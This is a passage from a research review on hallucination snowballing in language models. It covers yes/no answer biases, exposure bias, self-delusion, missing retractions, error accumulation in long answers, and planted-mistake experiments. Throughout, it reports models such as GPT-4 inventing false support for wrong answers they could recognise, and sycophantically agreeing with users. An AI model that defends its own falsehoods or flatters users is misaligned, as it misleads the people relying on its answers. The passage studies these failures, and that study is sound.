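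Habit may also explain part of the gain from step-by-step prompting. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, which used only primes, tested the models on 500 composites with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these prime. In one reply about a real prime, it listed every divisor it needed to try and declared that none worked, without showing any division. Chen and colleagues later measured 84% accuracy for the March version with step-by-step prompting, but their composites were chosen at random, so they included many even numbers and multiples of five. The prompt cut GPT-4's errors on primes from 74.8% to 7.4%, but some of that improvement may therefore have come from a change in its habitual answer from "composite" to "prime."

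A single bias toward "yes" or "no" cannot explain GPT-4's 83% error rate across the three sets. A model that always said "no" would be wrong only about the primes, for an overall error rate of 33%, and one that always said "yes" would be wrong 67% of the time. GPT-4 must have leaned toward "no" on primes and toward "yes" on senators and flights.

The recognition rates are more vulnerable to this objection, because "no" is the correct answer to the question used to check each false claim. On the primes, a model that always answered "no" would get every original question wrong and every check right, for a snowball rate of 100%. The March 2024 results are close to this. GPT-4 wrongly classified 98.8% of the primes as not prime, then rejected 96.8% of its own factorizations.

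Other research has found that models can lean toward "no." Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, GPT-4o chose the second label 37% of the time, but when "no" stood for that label, it said "no" 63% of the time. All five models shifted toward "no," and four still did so when "no" meant agreement. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

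Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes-or-no questions with a choice between two full statements. The yes-or-no format made models lean more toward negative answers, especially when they lacked the relevant knowledge. In that situation, a correct "no" would be mistaken for recognition. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no."

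A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a language model really recognizes a share k of its false claims and, when it can't tell, says "no" with probability d. The measured recognition rate is then

r = k + (1 − k) × d

GPT-4's 87% could mean that it recognized 87% of its false claims and never said "no" by default. If d is 0.5, it recognized 74%, and if d is 0.8, only 35%. Including true claims in the checks, such as whether 9685 is divisible by 13, would separate these cases. In this model, GPT-4 would wrongly reject a share (1 − k) × d of the true claims, and subtracting that share from r leaves k. Zhang and colleagues don't report that share.

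Some of their results count against a default "no." In 2023, GPT-3.5 accepted most of its false factors, so it had no strong lean toward "no" on those questions. GPT-4 also confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire and named Bowdoin College as his alma mater, neither of which a default "no" would produce. The Hale example is less clear, though, because naming Bowdoin doesn't contradict GPT-4's original reply, which said that Hale graduated from Bowdoin and later attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school. The check therefore didn't test the false claim about the law school.

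The flight questions are the best evidence that models state things they could recognize as false. All the facts are in the prompt, and checking a claim mostly requires looking for one flight in a short list. Always giving the same answer would not explain the result, because a model that always said "yes" would fail these checks and one that always said "no" would not have invented a route. A bias could explain it only if the model leaned toward "yes" when asked for a route and "no" when asked about a single flight.

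The check does not establish that the earlier wrong answer caused the false claim. It removes that answer, but it also asks the model to judge a claim instead of producing one, which may be easier. A better experiment would fix the first word of the reply as "yes" or "no" and compare the explanations that follow. An early answer does not always determine the explanation. In one reply described by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 began with "No," worked through the steps and correctly concluded that 17077 is prime.

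### Later tests of the same questions

These recognition rates describe models from 2023 and early 2024. The newest published rerun of the questions appears to be *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models, including the newer Llama 3, on all three question sets and told them to say "yes" or "no" first. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had a hallucination score of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B had 0.87. RedPajama 3B, a small model that did poorly on most other tasks, had the lowest and therefore best score, 0.39. A model that always said "no" would score 0.33, so a model can do well on these sets without reasoning well.

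Ravichander and colleagues also devised a test without a single fixed answer. In one example, the model must first say how many planets have names starting with M and then list them. The strongest models did best, though GPT-4 still scored 0.63. Neither test repeated the check in a new session, so the scores measure how often models committed to wrong answers or listed false items, not how often they could recognize their mistakes.

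The same is true of garak, a software tool for testing language models that includes the three sets. It checks only whether a reply starts with the wrong word, so it fails a model that opens with "No" and then corrects itself, and it can pass one that gives its reasoning first and then a wrong answer.

The old rates are a poor guide to current reasoning models, because these models don't meet the first of the two conditions, at least for the final answer.

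### Sycophancy, false premises and after-the-fact reasons

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, often by agreeing with an opinion they have stated. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) measures one form of it by comparing a model's yes-or-no answers with the belief expressed in the prompt. The question "Is 9677 a prime number?" expresses no belief, so GPT-4 was not being sycophantic when it answered no. But if a user insists that 9677 is composite, a sycophantic model may agree and then snowball by inventing factors.

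The first error can also come from the user, as a false premise in the prompt. In one test, Ravichander and colleagues asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 accepted essentially none of these premises, while OLMo 7B accepted 66%. GPT-4 could therefore reject these false premises and still invent support for its own wrong answers. It did worse when the false premise was less obvious, answering 39% of requests to list more items than exist, such as two continents with a V in their names.

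Newer models remain vulnerable to false information in the prompt. *PHRBench* (2026) added either a true or a false statement to questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. False statements lowered accuracy in all 18 models tested, by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. The models seldom both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer. These results show that errors in the context can spread to later reasoning, although the errors came from the benchmark rather than the models.

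Some researchers now use "snowballing" for these cases too. *MM-Snowball* (2026) plants a false statement in a conversation about an image and measures whether the model accepts it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) applies the term to false premises and repeated wrong answers, and attributes the effect to words in the context that strengthen associations with a false answer. The narrower meaning, in which a model defends its own mistake, is more useful here because instructions don't explain that behavior, whereas a model that relies on a false document may simply be following them.

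After-the-fact justification is a broader category than snowballing. It includes any explanation written after the answer, even a correct explanation of a correct answer. When the answer is wrong, the reasons still need not contain a false claim. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) forced incorrect verdicts on fact-checking models and examined the justifications they produced. Some justifications used only the evidence that favored the verdict, some contained faulty logic, and some supported a different verdict. Others cited evidence the models had not been given. Only this last kind could include snowballed hallucinations, and only if the model would reject the invented evidence when asked about it separately.

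## Why a model holds to its own earlier mistake

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why models defend errors they can recognize, as GPT-4 did when it gave 13 as a factor of 9677. The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the error persists | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias | The model learned from other people's text and has little practice continuing its own errors | Output gets worse after any unfamiliar text, whoever wrote it |
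| Self-delusion | The model takes its own statement as evidence, as if an informed person had written it | The model grows surer of an answer after giving it, unless the prompt already settles the question |
| Missing retractions | Training text seldom shows a writer making a false statement and taking it back | The model lets errors stand that it could correct, and examples of corrections change this |

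### Practice on other people's text

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model predicts each token from text that someone else wrote. Suppose a training page says that a museum opened in 1974, but the model gives 1972 the highest probability. Training penalizes the error, then has the model predict the next word from the sentence with "1974" in it. Training never has the model continue from its own wrong year, but in use it has to continue from whatever it has written. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) described this as the main difference between training and use, and *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) called the problem exposure bias.

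Robotics has the same problem. A program that learns to drive only from recordings of a good driver gets no examples of how to recover from the edge of the road. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes how a method called DAgger addresses this by training the learner in the situations it gets itself into. Scheduled sampling is a rough equivalent for text. At each step, it randomly gives the model either the true previous token or the model's own prediction, and it uses the prediction more often as training goes on. But the rest of the training sentence may not fit what the model predicted. If the sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk," the method teaches it to write "walk" again.

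Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found that it makes errors accumulate and leads to poor text, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, fails to capture the accumulation. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports contrary evidence from a test in which a model continued four kinds of 100-token opening: real text, the model's own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If exposure bias made errors accumulate, the shuffled and random openings should have produced badly distorted continuations, but even after random words, the output still had basic language structure.

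The effect persists in newer systems. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) studied student models that learn to reason by imitating a stronger teacher model. Students trained only on the teacher's text were vulnerable to their own deviations from it, and they were consistently more confident than the teacher in the tokens they had written.

Exposure bias does not explain why a model's next mistake would support its first, though it could explain why the model becomes less reliable after a mistake. GPT-4's false factorization was orderly and fluent, and it supported the wrong answer the model had already given.

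### A guess taken as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an explanation that does predict this. They were studying models that learn to act by imitating experts. Their example uses two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, but an example with two buttons illustrates the same point.

In each round, one of two buttons, A or B, is correct with equal probability, and an expert who knows which one always presses it. A model is trained on many rounds without being given the expert's knowledge. It learns to predict, correctly, that the expert will press A half the time and B half the time, and that the press will always succeed.

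Now the model has to press a button itself. It has no idea which is correct, so it imitates the expert's frequencies and happens to pick A. How likely is A to be correct? If the model treats the press as it would the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(A correct | A pressed) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's chances of pressing A when A is correct and when it is not. The model is now certain of success, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked B. But its own chance of pressing A, call it q, was the same whichever button was correct. The right calculation is therefore

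P(A correct | do(A pressed)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The first calculation is conditioning, which means updating on an observation, including updating beliefs about what caused it. The second treats the press as an intervention, written "do," which means that something other than its usual causes produced it. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but if you push the needle down by hand, you learn nothing about the weather. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of conditioning on one's own actions self-delusion. It arises when a hidden fact influences both the expert's action and the outcome.

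The same thing happens with an expert who is sometimes wrong. If the expert presses the correct button 90% of the time, conditioning on its own choice makes the model 90% sure of a choice that has a 50% chance of being right. Similarly, people who write down a museum's opening year have usually looked it up. The Ostrey model gave 1972 a probability of 40%, but once "1972" is in the text, the model treats it as written by someone who knew the year.

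Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that didn't know which machine was best played three 20-round games with each method. When it conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a bad machine in two games. In one of them, it chose machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three games.

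The imitator kept favoring machine 3 after losing because choosing it raised the odds more than the loss lowered them. An expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best one, so each choice by the imitator multiplies the odds that machine 3 is better than any given rival by 6. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine, so it divides the odds by 3. Each losing play therefore doubles the odds in favor of machine 3.

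In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but in ordinary generation the model conditions on both in the same way. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) apply this to hallucination in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In their example, a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper, then treats its own sentence as evidence that he did and keeps asserting it in what it writes next.

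### When there is no delusion

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when the context reveals the hidden fact. If the user pastes in the museum's leaflet, that settles the year, and the model's own "1974" adds no further evidence. The leaflet need not state the year outright. Ortega and colleagues say the difference is small whenever the available information reveals most of what the expert knew.

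A model is also right to condition on its earlier text when writing something makes it true. If a user asks for a story about an imaginary museum and the model writes that it opened in 1972, that becomes the opening year, and the model should keep to it so the story stays consistent. The same habit causes snowballing in factual answers.

Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion remains however good the model is and however much text of the same kind it is trained on. The benefit of DAgger over ordinary imitation, by contrast, shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. To remove self-delusion, they propose having the expert show, at each step, what the expert would have done in the model's place. Douglas and colleagues found that a model can also learn from the results of its own actions.

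The researchers used a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code, so whenever it flipped one of the last five switches, it had reason to predict success. They then trained it on its own games, with failures marked as failures. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance that the lock is open with the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had largely stopped treating its guesses as correct, though it had not learned the codes.

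Douglas and colleagues suggest that RLHF may help in the same way, since it also trains a model on its own output. But the padlock game gave accurate feedback on whether the code was right, which a reward model can't do for the Ostrey date if it can't check it.

The theory does not easily explain the flights GPT-4 invented in the snowballing experiment, because the prompt listed every real flight, so no information was hidden from the model. A possible reply is that the reasoning behind the answer was hidden. A person who writes "yes" when asked whether a route exists has normally traced one first, while the model may have been unable to do so before its first token. This reply extends the theory, since an ideal predictor would have worked out the answer from the list.

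### Confidence after answering

If models take their own answers as evidence, seeing an earlier answer should make them more confident in it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, mainly on Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again. The second time, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. In most conditions it also saw advice attributed to another language model.

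Across all conditions, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden, but it was overconfident by 0.21 when the answer was visible, even though it had received no new information. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

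Kumaran and colleagues ruled out simple copying with a trivial task about even numbers. When they replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own answer, so its answers still depended on the question. But two other results don't fit self-delusion neatly. The bias was about as strong when the prompt listed the latitudes of invented cities, so the facts were available. It also vanished when the researchers said that the first answer came from another model of similar size. If the model simply treated its own words as those of an informed writer, the bias should not have depended on whom the prompt named as their source.

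*Who Flips?* (2026) also tested how seven models responded to arguments against their answers. On average, a model changed its answer 7.1 percentage points more often when told that it had produced the argument itself in an earlier session than when the same argument was anonymous. A model's supposed past words can therefore lead it to abandon an answer as well as to keep one.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* asks whether a model that does not take back an error no longer recognizes it, or recognizes it but does not say so. Yang and Jia had three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, continue from wrong answers they had given earlier. One such answer named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, although the same model gave a different birthplace when asked separately. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers.

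Yang and Jia then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true answers from false ones on other question sets. On the models' own answers, the probe did not reliably predict whether an answer was right, but it was much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Shifting the model's activity toward "false" produced retractions more than 70% of the time, and shifting it toward "true" nearly eliminated them. The models therefore seem to represent their wrong answers as true while writing them, even when they can reject them later.

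This fits self-delusion, but the experiment does not show that writing the answer caused the mistaken reading, because the same association that led the model to name Clinton could have caused it. The shift also did not make the models better at telling wrong answers from right ones. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B took back 97% of its wrong answers, but about half of the answers it took back were right.

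### Text without retractions

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025, revised 2026) points to a gap in training data. People who write demonstrations for a model usually write only finished answers, so a model that imitates them has few examples of someone making a mistake, noticing it and correcting it.

Tsui compared how models respond to the same error in two positions. In one condition, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and software places the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply after the error. The measure of this difference is

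blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the correct answer. If accuracy is 90% after a user's error and 30% after the model's own supposed error, the blind spot is about 67%. If accuracy after a user's error is 0, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

Across 14 open models in non-reasoning modes, the average was 64.5%. Tsui used three sets of errors: trivial slips in counting and comparing, mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems, and real errors from model-written solutions to harder problems. The table gives average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

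| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial slips (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Inserted mathematical errors (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real mathematical errors (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models varied widely around the average. On the trivial slips, Llama 4 Scout recovered 97.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B 0.4%. Two commercial models also had sizable blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

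Tsui looked for a cause by counting words that often introduce a correction, including "wait," "but," "however," "no" and "hmm," in eight training sets. In five ordinary instruction sets, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference, since reasoning models write much longer texts and "but" often corrects nothing. Still, the ordinary sets seem to give a model few corrections to imitate.

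Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Part of that drop came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors. Its accuracy on them fell on two of the three sets, from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial slips and from 65.2% to 55.6% on the inserted mathematical errors. But on those sets its accuracy on errors in its own reply rose far more, from 13.6% to 61.9% and from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the improvement came from better self-correction. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic.

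Adding "Wait" required no training and reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Reasoning models, which often write such words unprompted, had little or no blind spot. Qwen3 14B's average accuracy after an error was 84.3% with written reasoning and 11.7% without it. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy without written reasoning to 86.8%. Every reply in these tests contained an error, so the tests don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

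Tsui also compared the internal activity of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, when an error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own reply. Tsui calls the average difference the conversational-role direction. Shifting Llama's activity along this direction, toward the state produced by a user's error, raised accuracy on the inserted mathematical errors from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. With the strongest shift, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error, as if its own words had become a message from the user. "Wait" hardly moved the models' activity along this direction, so it seems to work differently.

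Tsui acknowledges that where an error appears in a conversation is a separate factor from who wrote it. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can naturally stop after finishing its own answer. Yang and Jia found that Llama stopped right after the answer 74% of the time on one question set. Adding the word "is" after the answer forced it to continue and raised the share of wrong answers it took back from 26% to 57%. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 7B almost never stopped there and still took back only 11% of its wrong answers.

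### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, and many were mistakes the tested model would never have made. Tsui did this deliberately, because a model's failure to correct an error is informative only if the model knows enough to correct it. But as a result, the figure does not estimate how often models in ordinary use overlook errors they could fix.

Tsui took errors that small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models reached the correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Leaving out the two hardest sources of mathematics problems raised the figures for mathematical reasoning to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Tsui calls the 4.3% to 10.8% range a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model might notice an error without being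 able to solve the problem.

Even so, these results greatly limit what missing retractions can explain. For about nine in ten natural errors, moving the error did not lead to a correct answer, and the simplest explanation for many of them is that the model couldn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues reported much higher recognition rates, but they asked about one supporting claim at a time, and checking whether 13 divides 9677 is easier than repairing a whole solution.

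### How the explanations fit together

Exposure bias and missing retractions partly describe the same feature of the training data. The replies in demonstrations are nearly always right, so the model gets little practice at continuing from an error in a reply or retracting one. Self-delusion describes what a good predictor learns from such data. Because statements in the replies are almost always true, the model treats a statement's presence in its own reply as strong evidence that the statement is true, and it assigns a low probability to a retraction.

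Where the missing-retractions and exposure-bias explanations make different predictions, Tsui's results favor missing retractions. Unfamiliar text can't be the main problem if models correct the same wrong answer when it appears in a user's message. The examples that reduced Llama's blind spot also came from other models, so Llama improved without practicing on its own errors. The effect of "Wait" fits self-delusion as well. People who write "Wait" have usually noticed a mistake, so the word is evidence against the text before it.

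A shortage of retractions can explain why a model leaves "No, 9677 is not prime" uncorrected, but not why it then invents factors. Self-delusion explains this better, since a writer who says that a number is composite can normally name a factor. However, the evidence for self-delusion in large language models is indirect, because the clearest demonstrations use a simulated game and a small transformer that opens padlocks. A more direct test would give a model the same false answer twice, attributed once to someone who looked it up and once to someone who guessed, and compare how much false support the model adds. If self-delusion is the cause, the model should invent more when the answer is attributed to the person who looked it up.

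## Snowballing in long answers, step-by-step reasoning and groups of agents

The experiments with primes, senators and flights each examined one short answer and the reasons the model gave for it, but people often ask models for longer work. A biography may contain twenty claims and an agent may take hundreds of steps, and the model generates each one with all the earlier ones in its context. If one error makes the next more likely, reliability should fall as the text grows.

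### Errors toward the end of an answer

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for such a decline in eleven open models from three families, with their reasoning modes turned off. The models wrote biographies, answers to open-ended factual questions from the LongFact++ set, and descriptions of things that real users had asked chatbots about. A Claude model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against web pages. Chakrabarti then estimated the share of false claims (here, claims that the pages did not support) at the start and end of an answer.

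The paper opens with the claim that bigger models are less reliable. As models grow, the share of false claims at the start of an answer falls up to sevenfold, but the relative rise in that share over the answer grows up to 39-fold. The 39-fold figure compares two Qwen3 models writing biographies. The share of false claims rose by about 6% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and by about 230% in the one with 32 billion. But about 90% of the smaller model's claims were false at the start, so that share could have risen by at most 11%.

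Absolute rates show a different pattern from the relative rises. The table gives the share of false claims at the start and end of an answer for each model in the Qwen3 family. Each end rate is the start rate multiplied by one plus the relative rise. For the 32B model on LongFact++, that is 11.1% × (1 + 1.528), or about 28%.

| Qwen3 model | LongFact++ | Biographies | Things users asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
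| 0.6B | 63% → 72% | 97% → 99% | 89% → 92% |
| 1.7B | 38% → 57% | 90% → 95% | 66% → 88% |
| 4B | 27% → 49% | 67% → 92% | 59% → 82% |
| 8B | 21% → 42% | 42% → 69% | 50% → 87% |
| 14B | 19% → 34% | 16% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| 32B | 11% → 28% | 14% → 45% | 45% → 85% |

On LongFact++, the largest model is more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest is at the beginning, and each increase in size lowers the error rate at both points. On the other two sets, the 32B model makes more false claims at the end of an answer than the 14B model, though the estimates are imprecise. So bigger models are not less reliable in the ordinary sense, but they can lose much of their advantage by the end of an answer. On the third set, for example, the 32B model's error rate is about half that of the 0.6B model at the beginning but only slightly lower at the end.

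The decline could happen without snowballing, simply because the facts get harder toward the end. A biography usually opens with facts that many pages repeat, such as a person's nationality and occupation, and moves on to obscure ones.

### The claim after a false claim

Chakrabarti's second measure is closer to the question. It compares how often a claim is false when the claim just before it was false and when the claim just before it was true:

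relative risk = P(next claim false | this claim false) / P(next claim false | this claim true)

A model that has no information about a topic will produce long runs of false claims even if no false claim causes the next. To limit this effect, Chakrabarti used only answers with both true and false claims. The results cover the four smaller Qwen3 models.

| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference | Relative risk |
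|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

From 1.7 billion parameters upward, a false claim adds about 20 or 21 percentage points to the chance that the next one is false, whatever the model's size. Chakrabarti takes the steady rise in relative risk with size to mean that bigger models snowball faster, but the ratio rises because the larger models make fewer false claims after true ones.

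Even the 20 points may arise because neighboring claims often concern the same detail, rather than because one error leads to the next. A model that lacks information about someone's education may get the college, subject and year wrong in a row, but it would have got the year wrong even without naming a college. Leaving out answers that are entirely false does not remove this clustering.

### Changing the model's choices

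To test for a cause, Chakrabarti had a larger model read along as a smaller one wrote. For each candidate token x, the software compared the smaller model's probability, p_M, with the larger model's, p_O:

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

If the smaller model gives 1972 a 40% probability and the larger one gives it 10%, δ is about 1.4. If their probabilities for 1974 are 30% and 60%, δ is about −0.7. The average of δ measures how far apart the models are overall, and its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly they disagree about the candidates. Whenever the larger model strongly favored a token that the smaller one underrated, the software adjusted the smaller model's probabilities over a span of two tokens, which reduced the variance without changing the average.

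The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in the six models tested. It fell from 21.9% to 8.8% for Qwen3 14B and from 45.7% to 11.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so the drop is probably not due merely to disturbing the text. But these are best-case figures, because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. Four of the six models had only about 20 answers each. The method also needs a larger model at every step, so the results show that help from a stronger model can prevent false claims, but not that one false claim causes another.

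Chakrabarti tested that point more directly in a second version of the experiment, which took pairs of consecutive false claims and adjusted the probabilities only in the text between them. After the adjustment, 21% to 60% of the second claims were no longer false. However, the pairs were chosen because their second claims had been false, so some of those claims would have come out true if the model had written the passage again without the adjustment. In the table above, Qwen3 8B follows a false claim with a true one about half the time, but with the adjustment it did so in only 33% to 39% of cases. This comparison is rough because the prompts were a selected set and may have been harder than average. Without a control group in which the model rewrote the passage with no adjustment, nobody can say how much of the improvement the adjustment caused.

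Chakrabarti also reports that in a run of false claims, those after the first are harder to detect. Semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among sampled answers, was 28% to 34% lower for these later claims than for first ones, and the later claims were nearly four times as common. Similarly, the model's uncertainty about its next token jumps at the first false claim, but half of that increase is gone within one token.

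The entropy scores came from 25 fresh answers to the original prompt, none of which contained the error, so they don't show that the model became sure of its error because it had written it, which would be worrying. The software sorted the answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If nearly all of them omit an unusual detail from late in the original answer, they land in the same group and the entropy is low. The comparison also covers only false claims. If late true claims score lower too, the detector may still separate true claims from false ones as well as before.

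### Running totals

Errors in long factual answers can have several causes that are hard to separate, so a simpler task is useful. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and report the result. The prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model didn't have to plan.

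If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability p, it gets through t turns without error with probability pᵗ. The number of turns it can complete with a success rate of s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s, the chance of a run with no errors, set at 50%, a model that is right on 99% of turns lasts about 69 turns, and one that is right on 99.9% lasts about 693. This calculation assumes that errors accumulate but that one error doesn't make another more likely. The actual models did much worse than it predicts. Qwen3 32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

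Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. The decline could have come from earlier errors in the conversation or from its growing length. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

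Both explanations were partly right. Even when all the earlier answers in the history were correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This decline disappeared with size, and very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in every model run without reasoning, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

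This is much better evidence of causation than the relative risks, because the researchers chose the errors. It also shows something broader than snowballing, since a new addition error does not defend an old one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model continues the pattern in its history, so a history full of mistakes leads to more mistakes. In self-delusion, a model treats its own words as if an informed person had written them, whereas here it seems to continue them as if the writer were careless.

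With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that the models may have worked on each turn independently, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Gemma 3 models, which lacked such training, continued to self-condition even when asked to think step by step.

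### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

A wrong value can also persist without causing new errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B, with reasoning off, process a long list of records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the number in one of the model's answers to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count those later steps as correct, because each adds 1 to the previous number. The model was also roughly following its instructions, but the final count would still be 10 too high.

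*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chat already contains a wrong answer to the user's question. The wrong answer was either suggested by the user or presented as the model's own earlier reply, repeated over several turns. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate. On problems about shapes in space, accuracy fell by an average of 39% after a user's wrong suggestion and 37% after the model's supposed mistakes. On programming problems it fell by 45% and 36%, though these were problems each model had already failed once.

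Three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests after one planted mistake, and 24% to 62% after five. They were mostly copying the planted answer. On hard science questions with four options, 65% to 94% of wrong answers matched it after five earlier mistakes in the chat, depending on the model, compared with about a third expected by chance. Gemma 2 was about as prone to this with 9 billion parameters as with 2 billion.

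Nam and colleagues chose the planted options at random, so the models were not returning to answers they would have favored anyway. A model's accuracy on a question without the mistake poorly predicted whether it would resist the mistake. Knowing the answer therefore gives only limited protection, as when GPT-4 defended factors it could reject.

### Does reflection correct errors?

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "let me check," and continue. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that this helps against snowballing, but studies of what happens during these passages are less encouraging.

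Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another model to mark each place where a possible final answer appeared, and called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

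The 90% figure includes right answers that survived a check, so it overstates the problem. A more informative measure is how often a wrong answer is followed by a right one. In two smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained on reasoning examples, this rate was between 4% and 6%. Some of those problems were presumably too hard for the models, and the method does not count slips that a model catches before it reaches a first answer. But the rate did not improve when the researchers varied the share of training examples that included a successful correction from none to all. Tsui's training on reasoning text did help a small model, perhaps because the model was capable of fixing many of the errors planted in its replies.

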